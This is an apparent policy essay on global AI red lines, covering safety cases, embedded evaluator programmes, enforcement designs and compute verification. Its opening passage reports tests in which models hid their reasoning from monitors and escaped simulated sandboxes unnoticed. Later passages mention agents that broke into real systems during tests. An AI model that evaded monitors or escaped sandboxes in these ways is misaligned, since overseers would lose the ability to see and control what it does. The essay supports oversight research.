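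One such property is that a model has to solve hard problems by writing down its reasoning, which a monitor can then read. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working, even when they would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, although this was still difficult for them over tens of thousands of words.

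AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% covers only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. Even so, a developer could not assume from these results that monitoring fails only 1% of the time. If it failed 45% of the time in the sketch above, and the failure rates of the other two steps stayed the same, the combined failure rate would rise from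 one in a million to 45 in a million.

### The audits that Venice asks for

A regulator needs to know whether a developer's safety case is true. Under the IDAIS text from Venice, independent auditors would check this with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Auditors can search the records for test results that the safety case leaves out, and check the systems to confirm that a safeguard is switched on. Staff can explain how the company works in practice, including which rules people ignore when a deadline is close.

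Unless a state also adopts the optional requirement for expert approval, outside reviewers can report a problem but cannot stop a release.

In autumn 2026 two companies began voluntarily offering some of this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff were receiving "employee-like" access. They have company equipment and workspace, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they can also use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also notes that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

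OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers work by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

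Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail on the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can read models' raw reasoning, selected safety evaluations and safety-case documentation. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment beyond the cost of computing and facilities.

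| | Venice statement | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who requires the audit | States | Nobody; the company volunteered | Nobody; the company volunteered |
| Access | Enough staff, systems and records to verify the developer's claims | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Not specified | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish; OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
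| Power to stop a release | Optional, through expert approval | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to.

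Two of OpenAI's conditions would be serious weaknesses in a Venice-style audit. First, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This gives OpenAI some control over the most useful kind of access, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Second, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare site included internal models, so the public would not learn about some of the systems most likely to cause trouble. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but no government will.

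Both companies go further than the Venice statement by letting evaluators study models that are not yet ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A law that copied the Venice wording would require audits only before deployment, so it could miss both incidents during development and flaws in a company's procedures.

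It would also need rules on who qualifies as an auditor. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which excludes people who hold equity in the company, for example. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Outsiders could reasonably ask how independent Accenture will be in a joint project of that size.

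Besides good access, evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said, according to EconoTimes. The need for repeatable tests is a problem for the Venice definition of a safety case, because scientists are usually convinced by results that others can repeat, and few people can repeat a test on a secret model inside a company's offices.

### Can anyone reach high confidence?

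One objection is that no developer could meet this standard. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) note that developers often phrase the main claim of a safety case as a simple yes or no, for example that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable risk". They argue that in practice developers often cannot make such a claim with complete certainty.

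Industries with decades of experience have the same difficulty. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) point to the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly a safety assessment can go wrong, and argue that risk estimates should allow for this more explicitly. A simple calculation shows how much difference it makes:

overall risk = (chance the case is right × risk if right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if wrong)

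Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of one in a million and is 99% sure that the argument behind that figure is sound. If the argument is wrong, the rate could be one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Running more trials to improve the one-in-a-million figure would hardly change the overall risk.

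Developers can address this without being certain. Strigini (2025) recommends "backup claims", weaker claims that would still hold if the main one failed. If the developer in the example could show that the rate would be at most one in 10,000 even if its main argument were wrong, the overall risk would fall to about two in a million. A regulator could reasonably ask for backup claims in every safety case, which would define "high confidence" more practically than the Venice text does.

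Supporters of the standard reply that developers who still cannot reach an acceptable figure should not deploy the model. Stuart Russell made this argument to journalists when the Global Call was launched. He said companies can comply with red lines by not building artificial general intelligence until they know how to make it safe, just as nuclear engineers did not build power plants until they had some idea how to stop them from exploding. The reply follows from the burden of proof, which requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

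This is persuasive for models that could cause a catastrophe, but supporters should be open about the consequences. If nobody can currently produce a convincing case, the requirement amounts to a moratorium on models above the threshold, and the public would lose the benefits of those models while it lasted. Stopping is at least possible in practice. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold after concluding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

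Refusing deployment would also remove only part of the danger. The Venice signatories required a safety case only before deployment, so a developer that failed to produce one could keep training the model and using it internally. Governments could prevent this by also requiring expert approval before further training.

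## Who would enforce the rules, and with what penalties?

A requirement for expert approval before further training only works if someone can stop a developer who continues without that approval. The IDAIS statements and the Global Call's FAQ assign enforcement to different bodies. The Beijing signatories wanted penalties for countries with inadequate rules, while the Call's organisers want penalties for companies that break the rules.

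### Four enforcement designs

| | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai | Global Call FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | National regulators, in line with global standards | States, starting with a minimum set of measures; an international body may add standards later | An international body coordinates standards | Governments, through a treaty and national laws |
| Who checks compliance | An international audit | National authorities and outside auditors, with the international body joining later | An international body coordinates verification | National regulators and an international technical body |
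| Who faces the checks | Countries | Developers, and later countries | Not specified | Companies, wherever they are |
| Penalty | Loss of access to global markets | Later, penalties between states, such as loss of market access | None mentioned | "Severe penalties" under national law |

The Shanghai entries come from the organisers' summary on the IDAIS website. Tsinghua IIIS's notice on the London statement mentions no enforcement body.

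The Beijing and Global Call designs have opposite gaps in their penalties. The IDAIS statement from Beijing specifies no penalty for a developer that breaks the rules in a country that has passed its audit, and the Global Call's FAQ specifies none for a government that joins the treaty but never enforces it.

The Venice signatories wanted to address both who would enforce the rules and what the penalties would be, but their IDAIS statement leaves penalties between states for later. Until then, the international body it proposes could only persuade governments to adopt the minimum measures.

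The Global Call for AI Red Lines FAQ also leaves unclear whether its technical verification body and the independent body overseeing the treaty are the same organisation. A single organisation would need both engineers to test models and authority over governments to oversee the treaty.

### What happens when a country fails its audit?

The Beijing text covers the market-access condition in one sentence. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had described a similar scheme in detail about seven months earlier. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, later signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

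"International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach" proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, examines both a country's rules and how well they work. It compares the rules with 40 recommendations and judges their effectiveness by 11 outcomes. In a similar audit for AI, a country with a good law on frontier models, but a regulator whose five employees had never inspected anything, would do well on its law and badly on its results.

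The auditors would probably give the country time to improve. After the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, found problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train people there. Trager and colleagues would also let the new organisation monitor companies for any government that lacked the staff. The Beijing text doesn't provide for time to improve or for help.

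If the country still fell short, it would lose its certificate. The organisation could not close a border, so each certified state would have to act under its own law. Aviation works this way. ICAO publishes its audit results, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then bar a country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related rules.

A country can keep out an airliner more easily than an AI model, though. Regulators could order app stores and cloud companies to drop the company's model, but they would struggle to tell whether a foreign carmaker had used it to design brakes. If the company had published the model's weights, users in certified states would already have copies. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

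### The dispute reaches trade law

The country could then complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid members to discriminate between trading partners. Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions could be legal, because WTO agreements make exceptions for protecting life and health and for essential security interests. They expect that a restriction may have to pass a "necessity test" with four parts:

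- how important the protected interest is
- how much the restriction contributes to protecting it
- how much it limits trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

They think the first part would be easy to meet, but the second and fourth would depend on the design. The imaginary country has a good argument on the fourth. Its company may be careful, so other states could test the company's model instead of banning everything from the country. The importing states would reply that they can't supervise training from abroad, and that testing the finished model may miss dangerous abilities.

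The closest precedent is a trade dispute over shrimp. The United States allowed imports of wild shrimp only from countries it had certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the policy's aim but ruled against how the United States had applied it. American officials had required other countries to copy the US programme, given them no proper hearing and negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised policy.

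An AI audit would therefore be easier to defend legally if it assessed results, let countries respond to criticism and treated them all alike. Basing it on an international standard would also help, because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on such standards.

Winning might not help the imaginary excluded country much, and it would probably do better to hire more inspectors. Antigua and Barbuda won a case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling, but the United States did not lift them. Two years later, arbitrators limited Antigua's retaliation to $21 million a year. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments, so a government that loses can often appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

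### Is losing market access a strong enough threat?

The answer depends mainly on how much a country sells to certified states. Its annual loss would be roughly

lost sales = foreign AI sales × share sold to certified states.

Suppose the country's AI industry earns €10 billion a year abroad and proper regulation would cost €1 billion. If 60% of those sales go to certified states, failing the audit would cost €6 billion, so regulation is much cheaper. If 5% do, failing would cost only €0.5 billion, and the country might prefer to fail. The two costs are equal at 10%, so a small group of certified states might have little influence.

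Trager and colleagues suggest that a state should lose its certification if it refuses to restrict imports from uncertified countries. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. But if a very large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

The precedents give some support to this approach. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they note that money laundering is hard to measure. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew more than a thousandfold. But aircraft also became much more reliable over that period. There is therefore better evidence that countries change their laws to keep access to markets than that these changes reduce harm.

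The Beijing signatories expected the condition to effectively prevent dangerous systems. That is too optimistic, because a government that wants a model for its army doesn't need to export it, and a country with a huge home market can do without some foreign customers.

### Licences for companies

The Global Call's organisers want national regulators to license advanced AI systems, but they don't explain what a licence would cover. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds:

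- **Models:** a developer would need a licence to develop and deploy a model above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to describe the project to the regulator before starting.
- **Companies:** a developer that uses large amounts of compute would have to show that its security is good and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres:** an operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers or projects.

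The example threshold is a tenth of the EU's, so it would have covered DeepSeek-V3. The data-centre licence may be the most useful of the three, because a developer that wanted to train a model in secret would need help from an operator that could lose its whole business for taking part.

Licensing takes a lot of skilled staff, and companies can usually pay them more than governments can. At the London session in December 2025, participants discussed a possible solution, which The Future Society calls an Independent Oversight Marketplace. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk and license private organisations to check whether models met it. A developer whose model failed the check could lose its operating licence.

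Some American states are trying out parts of this idea, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Connecticut passed a bill in May 2026 for a pilot programme with up to five verification organisations. Virginia's law asks a state commission to study whether such organisations would be feasible and useful. California's SB 813 lets organisations apply to a state agency for official status but doesn't require any developer to use them. A developer that expected to fail could avoid the evaluation, so SB 813 is much weaker than the licences and mandatory audits in the FAQ.

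### The powers the European Commission already has

The FAQ doesn't define a "severe" penalty, but EU law specifies the penalties AI providers can face. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

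The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

Even the European fine may not deter a company that expects to get away with a breach. If the €20 billion company thought it had a 10% chance of a maximum fine, the expected cost would be €60 million, or about one day's turnover. A restriction on sales could cost much more. If the company made a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing that market would cost it €4 billion a year in revenue.

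The EU also imposes a market-access condition, but it applies to individual models rather than countries. An American company has to comply if it wants to sell in Europe, whether or not the US government agrees. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing to let it evaluate a model. Companies can challenge fines at the EU's Court of Justice, whose judgments member states have already agreed to accept. A new global body would have no such court unless its treaty created one.

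However, a developer can put a model on the market without the Commission's approval, and the Commission can step in afterwards. The FAQ's licences and the expert approval that Venice made optional would both apply earlier.

The first big test of enforcement may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies' agents had broken into real systems during tests.

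The Commission may find it hard to apply the Act to those tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers them, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real systems. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and these companies had meant to keep their agents inside a simulation. If the lawyers are right, Europe's strongest penalties would not apply to some of the most serious incidents so far.

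### What nuclear and chemical inspectors may do

The FAQ's model for an international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has limited power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and review camera footage to detect whether a country has diverted enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. A government can reject individual inspectors, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection.

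If the IAEA's board finds a breach, it can withdraw technical help and report the country to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and each of its five permanent members, the same five nuclear powers, can veto them.

This process can be slow. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, 52 months later. METR estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months. If that continued, the length would grow about 170-fold in 52 months. Trager and colleagues also consider referral to the Council too political and too slow for AI.

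The body proposed in the FAQ would copy only part of the IAEA. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the IAEA has three main tasks: setting standards for safeguards, carrying out inspections, and promoting nuclear research and sharing its benefits. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The proposed body would offer them nothing similar. The Beijing signatories did want to share the benefits of AI, so their proposal is closer to that bargain.

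The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may be a better model, because it regularly inspects private chemical plants as well as government sites. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The accused government may cover sensitive equipment and limit where inspectors go, but it can't refuse the inspection. The executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. However, no government requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years.

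The penalties are modest. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. Syria had joined in 2013, and other countries had helped to destroy the stockpile it declared. The Global Call for AI Red Lines FAQ credits the OPCW with overseeing the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That is a great achievement, but the total leaves out any weapons that countries did not declare.

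The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a small market-access condition, which bars members from trading certain dangerous chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The Beijing proposal would apply the same idea to a much larger and less clearly defined group of products.

| | Nuclear material | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors count? | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Declared weapons, and the output of chemical plants | Advanced chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |
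| Who owns it? | Governments and heavily regulated companies | Governments own the weapons; private companies own most plants | Mostly private companies |
| Who can refuse an inspector? | Governments can reject individuals; recognised nuclear powers choose which sites to open | Members can limit access but can't refuse a challenge inspection | Any government, because no treaty requires it to admit one |

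AI differs most from nuclear material in that inspectors can't detect theft by counting what is left. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged, and a copy of a model with 400 billion parameters fits on a portable drive.

Chips are a better target. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes a draft article under which states would report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware. The reporting procedure would also have to help inspectors detect secret sites. But highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, whereas the same chips can recommend films or train a model that designs pathogens. Inspectors could therefore use a count of chips to identify who was able to break a rule, but they would need other methods to find out who had broken it.

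Private ownership need not keep inspectors out, as the OPCW's work shows. A treaty binds governments, which then pass laws that let inspectors into private buildings. The bigger problem is that inspectors might learn technical secrets there. Trager and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that makes training ten times more efficient, which an inspector could remember and pass on to a rival country.

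The comparison with the IAEA fails on the right to refuse. The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and the countries with the most dangerous technology are largely exempt. If the United States and China had the nuclear powers' exemption, an AI agency would mainly inspect countries that have little of the relevant technology.

### Objections from governments and critics

The United States and China may refuse to cooperate. Participants in the London session considered coordination between the two a precondition for any universal red line on loss of control, and thought it hard to achieve for now. Recent diplomacy supports their pessimism. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the United States took part in the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI only at working level. China and 28 other countries have founded a World AI Cooperation Organization,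 but no major Western economy has joined, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

The nuclear powers also had reason to support the IAEA because none of them wanted more countries to have the bomb. That incentive is weaker for AI. Trager and colleagues expect powerful states to worry that inspections would reveal their companies' secrets to rivals, but they still see some common ground, because no major power wants a global catastrophe or wants small groups to have access to dangerous models.

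Supporters can reply that a smaller group could start without the great powers. The FAQ cites the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which middle powers and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia moved to leave. An AI treaty that excluded the countries where companies build most frontier models would do even less.

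The EU's approach is a better reply, since it reaches American companies through their sales. But participants in London warned that companies might withdraw their services from places with strict rules. The US government could also respond with tariffs, as President Trump threatened to do in 2025 over other countries' digital rules.

Governments may support the idea of a global regulator but be unwilling to obey one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) predicted that states would at first be reluctant to hand over decisions, especially on AI weapons and some kinds of data mining, because these affect national security. It still concluded that an organisation with binding powers would be the better regulator.

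Certifying countries partly addresses this problem. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the international organisation would judge the regulators, so its staff would have little need to see a company's code. This protects secrets but makes the system depend on honest national regulators. A government that wanted its companies to win a race could tell its regulator to be lenient, and auditors who saw only the regulator's files might not notice.

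Military AI would probably remain outside the system. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI and want a separate process for the rest. The EU's AI Act exempts systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions in other countries' rules. A company that trains one model for both civilian and military customers would be a difficult case.

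Critics of licensing worry that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Those companies can afford lawyers, safety teams and months of audits, but a new competitor may not be able to. Participants in London mentioned the risk of regulatory capture and of private influence on national laws. Private certifiers could add to this risk if developers chose and paid them, since a strict certifier might lose customers to a lenient one.

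High compute thresholds would spare most small companies. A regulator could also assign certifiers at random and collect their fees itself. For an international body, Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood. Its environmental, social and economic members sit in three chambers with equal votes, so companies can't outvote everyone else. Neither the IDAIS statements nor the Global Call includes such safeguards.

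### Decisions that none of the texts makes

The signatories and organisers also left out the questions that diplomats usually argue about longest. The first is voting. With one vote per country, states without frontier developers could impose rules on the few that have them. If decisions had to be unanimous, any of those few could block them. Trager and colleagues suggest looking at weighted votes, permanent seats or the IAEA's approach, which reserves board places for the ten countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. An AI version could reassign those places as other countries caught up, but it would give the most influence to the countries with the most to lose from strict rules.

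How to fund the international body is also unresolved. The Venice statement proposes funds for research but no budget for the body itself. If member governments paid according to the size of their economies, the United States and China would provide much of the money and could threaten to withhold it. Fees from developers would avoid that problem but would make the body dependent on the companies it checks.

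It is also unclear which institution the body would belong to and where it would be based. In a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng, Wang and colleagues favour a global framework centred on the UN. Trager and colleagues are unsure that the body should belong to the UN, because the UN's most powerful members disagree so much about AI. They also consider an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private organisations. These would be quicker to set up, but governments might not accept their decisions as legitimate. A headquarters in Washington or Beijing would raise doubts about the body's neutrality.

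The rules would be hardest to enforce against a major power. Under the Beijing design, if the United States or China broke them, other countries would have to stop using that country's AI products. By then, their hospitals and banks might depend on those products, so the penalty would hurt the countries imposing it, perhaps more than the offender.

A ban on one AI model would be easier to carry out than a ban on a whole country's AI, and aviation has a precedent for banning a single product. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU followed a day later. The FAA still considered it safe to fly at that point, and grounded it on the third day. The foreign regulators acted against a major American product without waiting for an international body or Washington's permission. They could do so because they already had the legal power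 to ground aircraft and because airlines had other planes to fly.

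## How would compliance be checked, and who would pay for the research?

Outsiders can't see which models a data centre's chips are training, so governments that agreed to limit AI would need verification methods, which let a state or outside body establish whether a safety claim or treaty declaration is true. The IDAIS signatories in Venice called for three processes, the third of which was research on these methods.

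States would first use the verification methods to check developers' claims, such as whether the safeguards described in a safety case are switched on. Later, they would also use them to check one another's declarations of large training runs. The methods would have to protect companies' and governments' secrets.

Existing rules fall far short of this. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's compute threshold and the 2023 US reporting rule both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

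Weak verification can also limit what governments agree to. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws warnings for AI from arms control, starting with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. The United States wanted about seven on-site inspections a year, the Soviet Union offered three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but allowed tests underground.

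### Audits by third parties

The Venice statement lists three kinds of verification: third-party audits, software records, and mechanisms on AI chips. Under a treaty, auditors would review individual models before release and also visit data centres, where they would count the chips, compare the count with the state's declaration, and talk to staff.

An inspection can prove that a site contains the declared hardware and that a safeguard was working that day, but not what the chips did last month or that the state has no other site. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, designed to catch a party actively deceiving the inspectors, would add short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample chips, but the researchers who proposed them judged them not yet feasible.

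Staff may reveal violations that a visit misses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblowers and interviews to be critical if governments need verification soon, because neither requires new technology. However, Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well these methods would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie, and a government can threaten its own citizens.

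Inspections also expose information unrelated to the agreement. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centres apart from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors could examine the AI data centres closely without seeing the other sites. This would be cheap for new data centres but would do little for those already in use.

### Software records

Cloud companies already keep an audit trail for billing, a record of how many chips each customer used and for how long. Ansari considers these records usable now, although they leave out chips that developers run on their own premises and don't show when a customer splits its work among several companies. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against users who disguise their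 work.

A state or company could also edit its own records, but cryptographic hashes make this harder to hide. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered even slightly, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. A developer could therefore give inspectors the hashes during training and keep the files private. If the inspectors later asked for a file, an altered version would not match the hash they already had.

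In proof of training, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and hands over a hash of each copy. Inspectors later choose one interval and rerun that part of the training on computers that both sides trust. If the result matches the next saved copy, that is good evidence that the declared data and code produced the model. It does not rule out that the developer trained other models, and Ansari judges that the method still needs research.

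*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that would cover a whole data centre. Devices on every external cable would hash all the traffic, and the operator would keep the original data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator could monitor that connection to make sure nothing else leaked. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and demand the matching data, which would go to a secure facility for checking.

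If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching the operator, however much traffic there is, but the chance falls to about 3% if only one record in 100,000 is false. Inspectors would therefore need to check suspicious records as well as random ones.

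The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending the results of an undeclared training run out of the building over the cables, but it would not stop the run itself. The researchers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, a small sum for something that could support a treaty. The design depends on physical monitoring of the site and would not help find data centres that a state has not declared.

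### Mechanisms on AI chips

The most useful mechanism for checking a compute threshold would be a meter on the chip that counts the operations it performs and that its owner cannot alter. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak protection against a determined cheat.

A secure meter could show how much computing a chip had done, but not whether the resulting model was dangerous. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the meters would be in wide use sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. Until then, a state could train models on older chips without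 meters.

Checking a chip's location is closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem further away but not closer. Ansari reports an estimate that setting up and running a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Governments may pay for this even without an AI treaty, since location checks are also a key proposal for enforcing American export controls, according to CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*.

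Governments might also distrust the secure chips themselves. The Chinese government, for example, might suspect that an American chip with a built-in monitor also contained a back door. Some designs would let an outside authority switch chips off remotely, and many states would not accept giving a rival that power.

### Has a state declared every large training run?

Suppose a state declares three large training runs and says there were no others. Checking the three is the easier part, because inspectors know where to look. To check that there were no others, they would need to account for all the chips the state could have used.

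| What inspectors need to establish | Evidence that would support it | How a run could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| They know about all the state's AI chips | Sales and production records from the few companies that make advanced chips | Someone bought chips before the records began, or smuggled them |
| Known data centres did only the declared work | Logs, power readings, inspections and whistleblowers | The operator recorded training as other work |
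| There are no hidden data centres | Satellite images, electricity records and intelligence | The site is small or deliberately concealed |
| The state did not train models elsewhere | Reports from foreign cloud companies | It used chips in a country outside the agreement, or linked many small sites |

For known data centres, inspectors could compare the declared work with what the chips were able to do. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. A data centre with 20,000 such chips could perform this much computing in 100 days:

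20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the state declared one run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP there, the size of the earlier example model, 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be left to explain, more than three times the EU's threshold. The chips may have been answering users' questions or sitting idle, which inspectors could confirm from customer records or a drop in power use. Inspectors could use the calculation to decide what to ask about, but it can't prove that a secret run took place.

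Finding hidden sites is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is only a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since many of those chips probably belong to ordinary small companies. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. In a survey of large data centres, Epoch AI identified sites holding only 15% of the chips, although it was not looking for smaller sites.

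Satellites can reliably spot data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, mainly because of the cooling equipment. This figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding the largest would be difficult.

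At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 290 days. A site with 1,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the EU's threshold. Satellites would therefore be fairly good at finding sites that could quickly train a model above today's thresholds, if nobody had tried to hide them. But if better training methods cut the computing needed to a tenth, the site with 1,000 chips could take about 29 days to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

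The case for tracking chips early is strong because very few companies make the most advanced chips, the memory they need or the machines that produce them. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before tracking began. Ansari warns that chip production may become less concentrated before the more advanced verification methods are ready.

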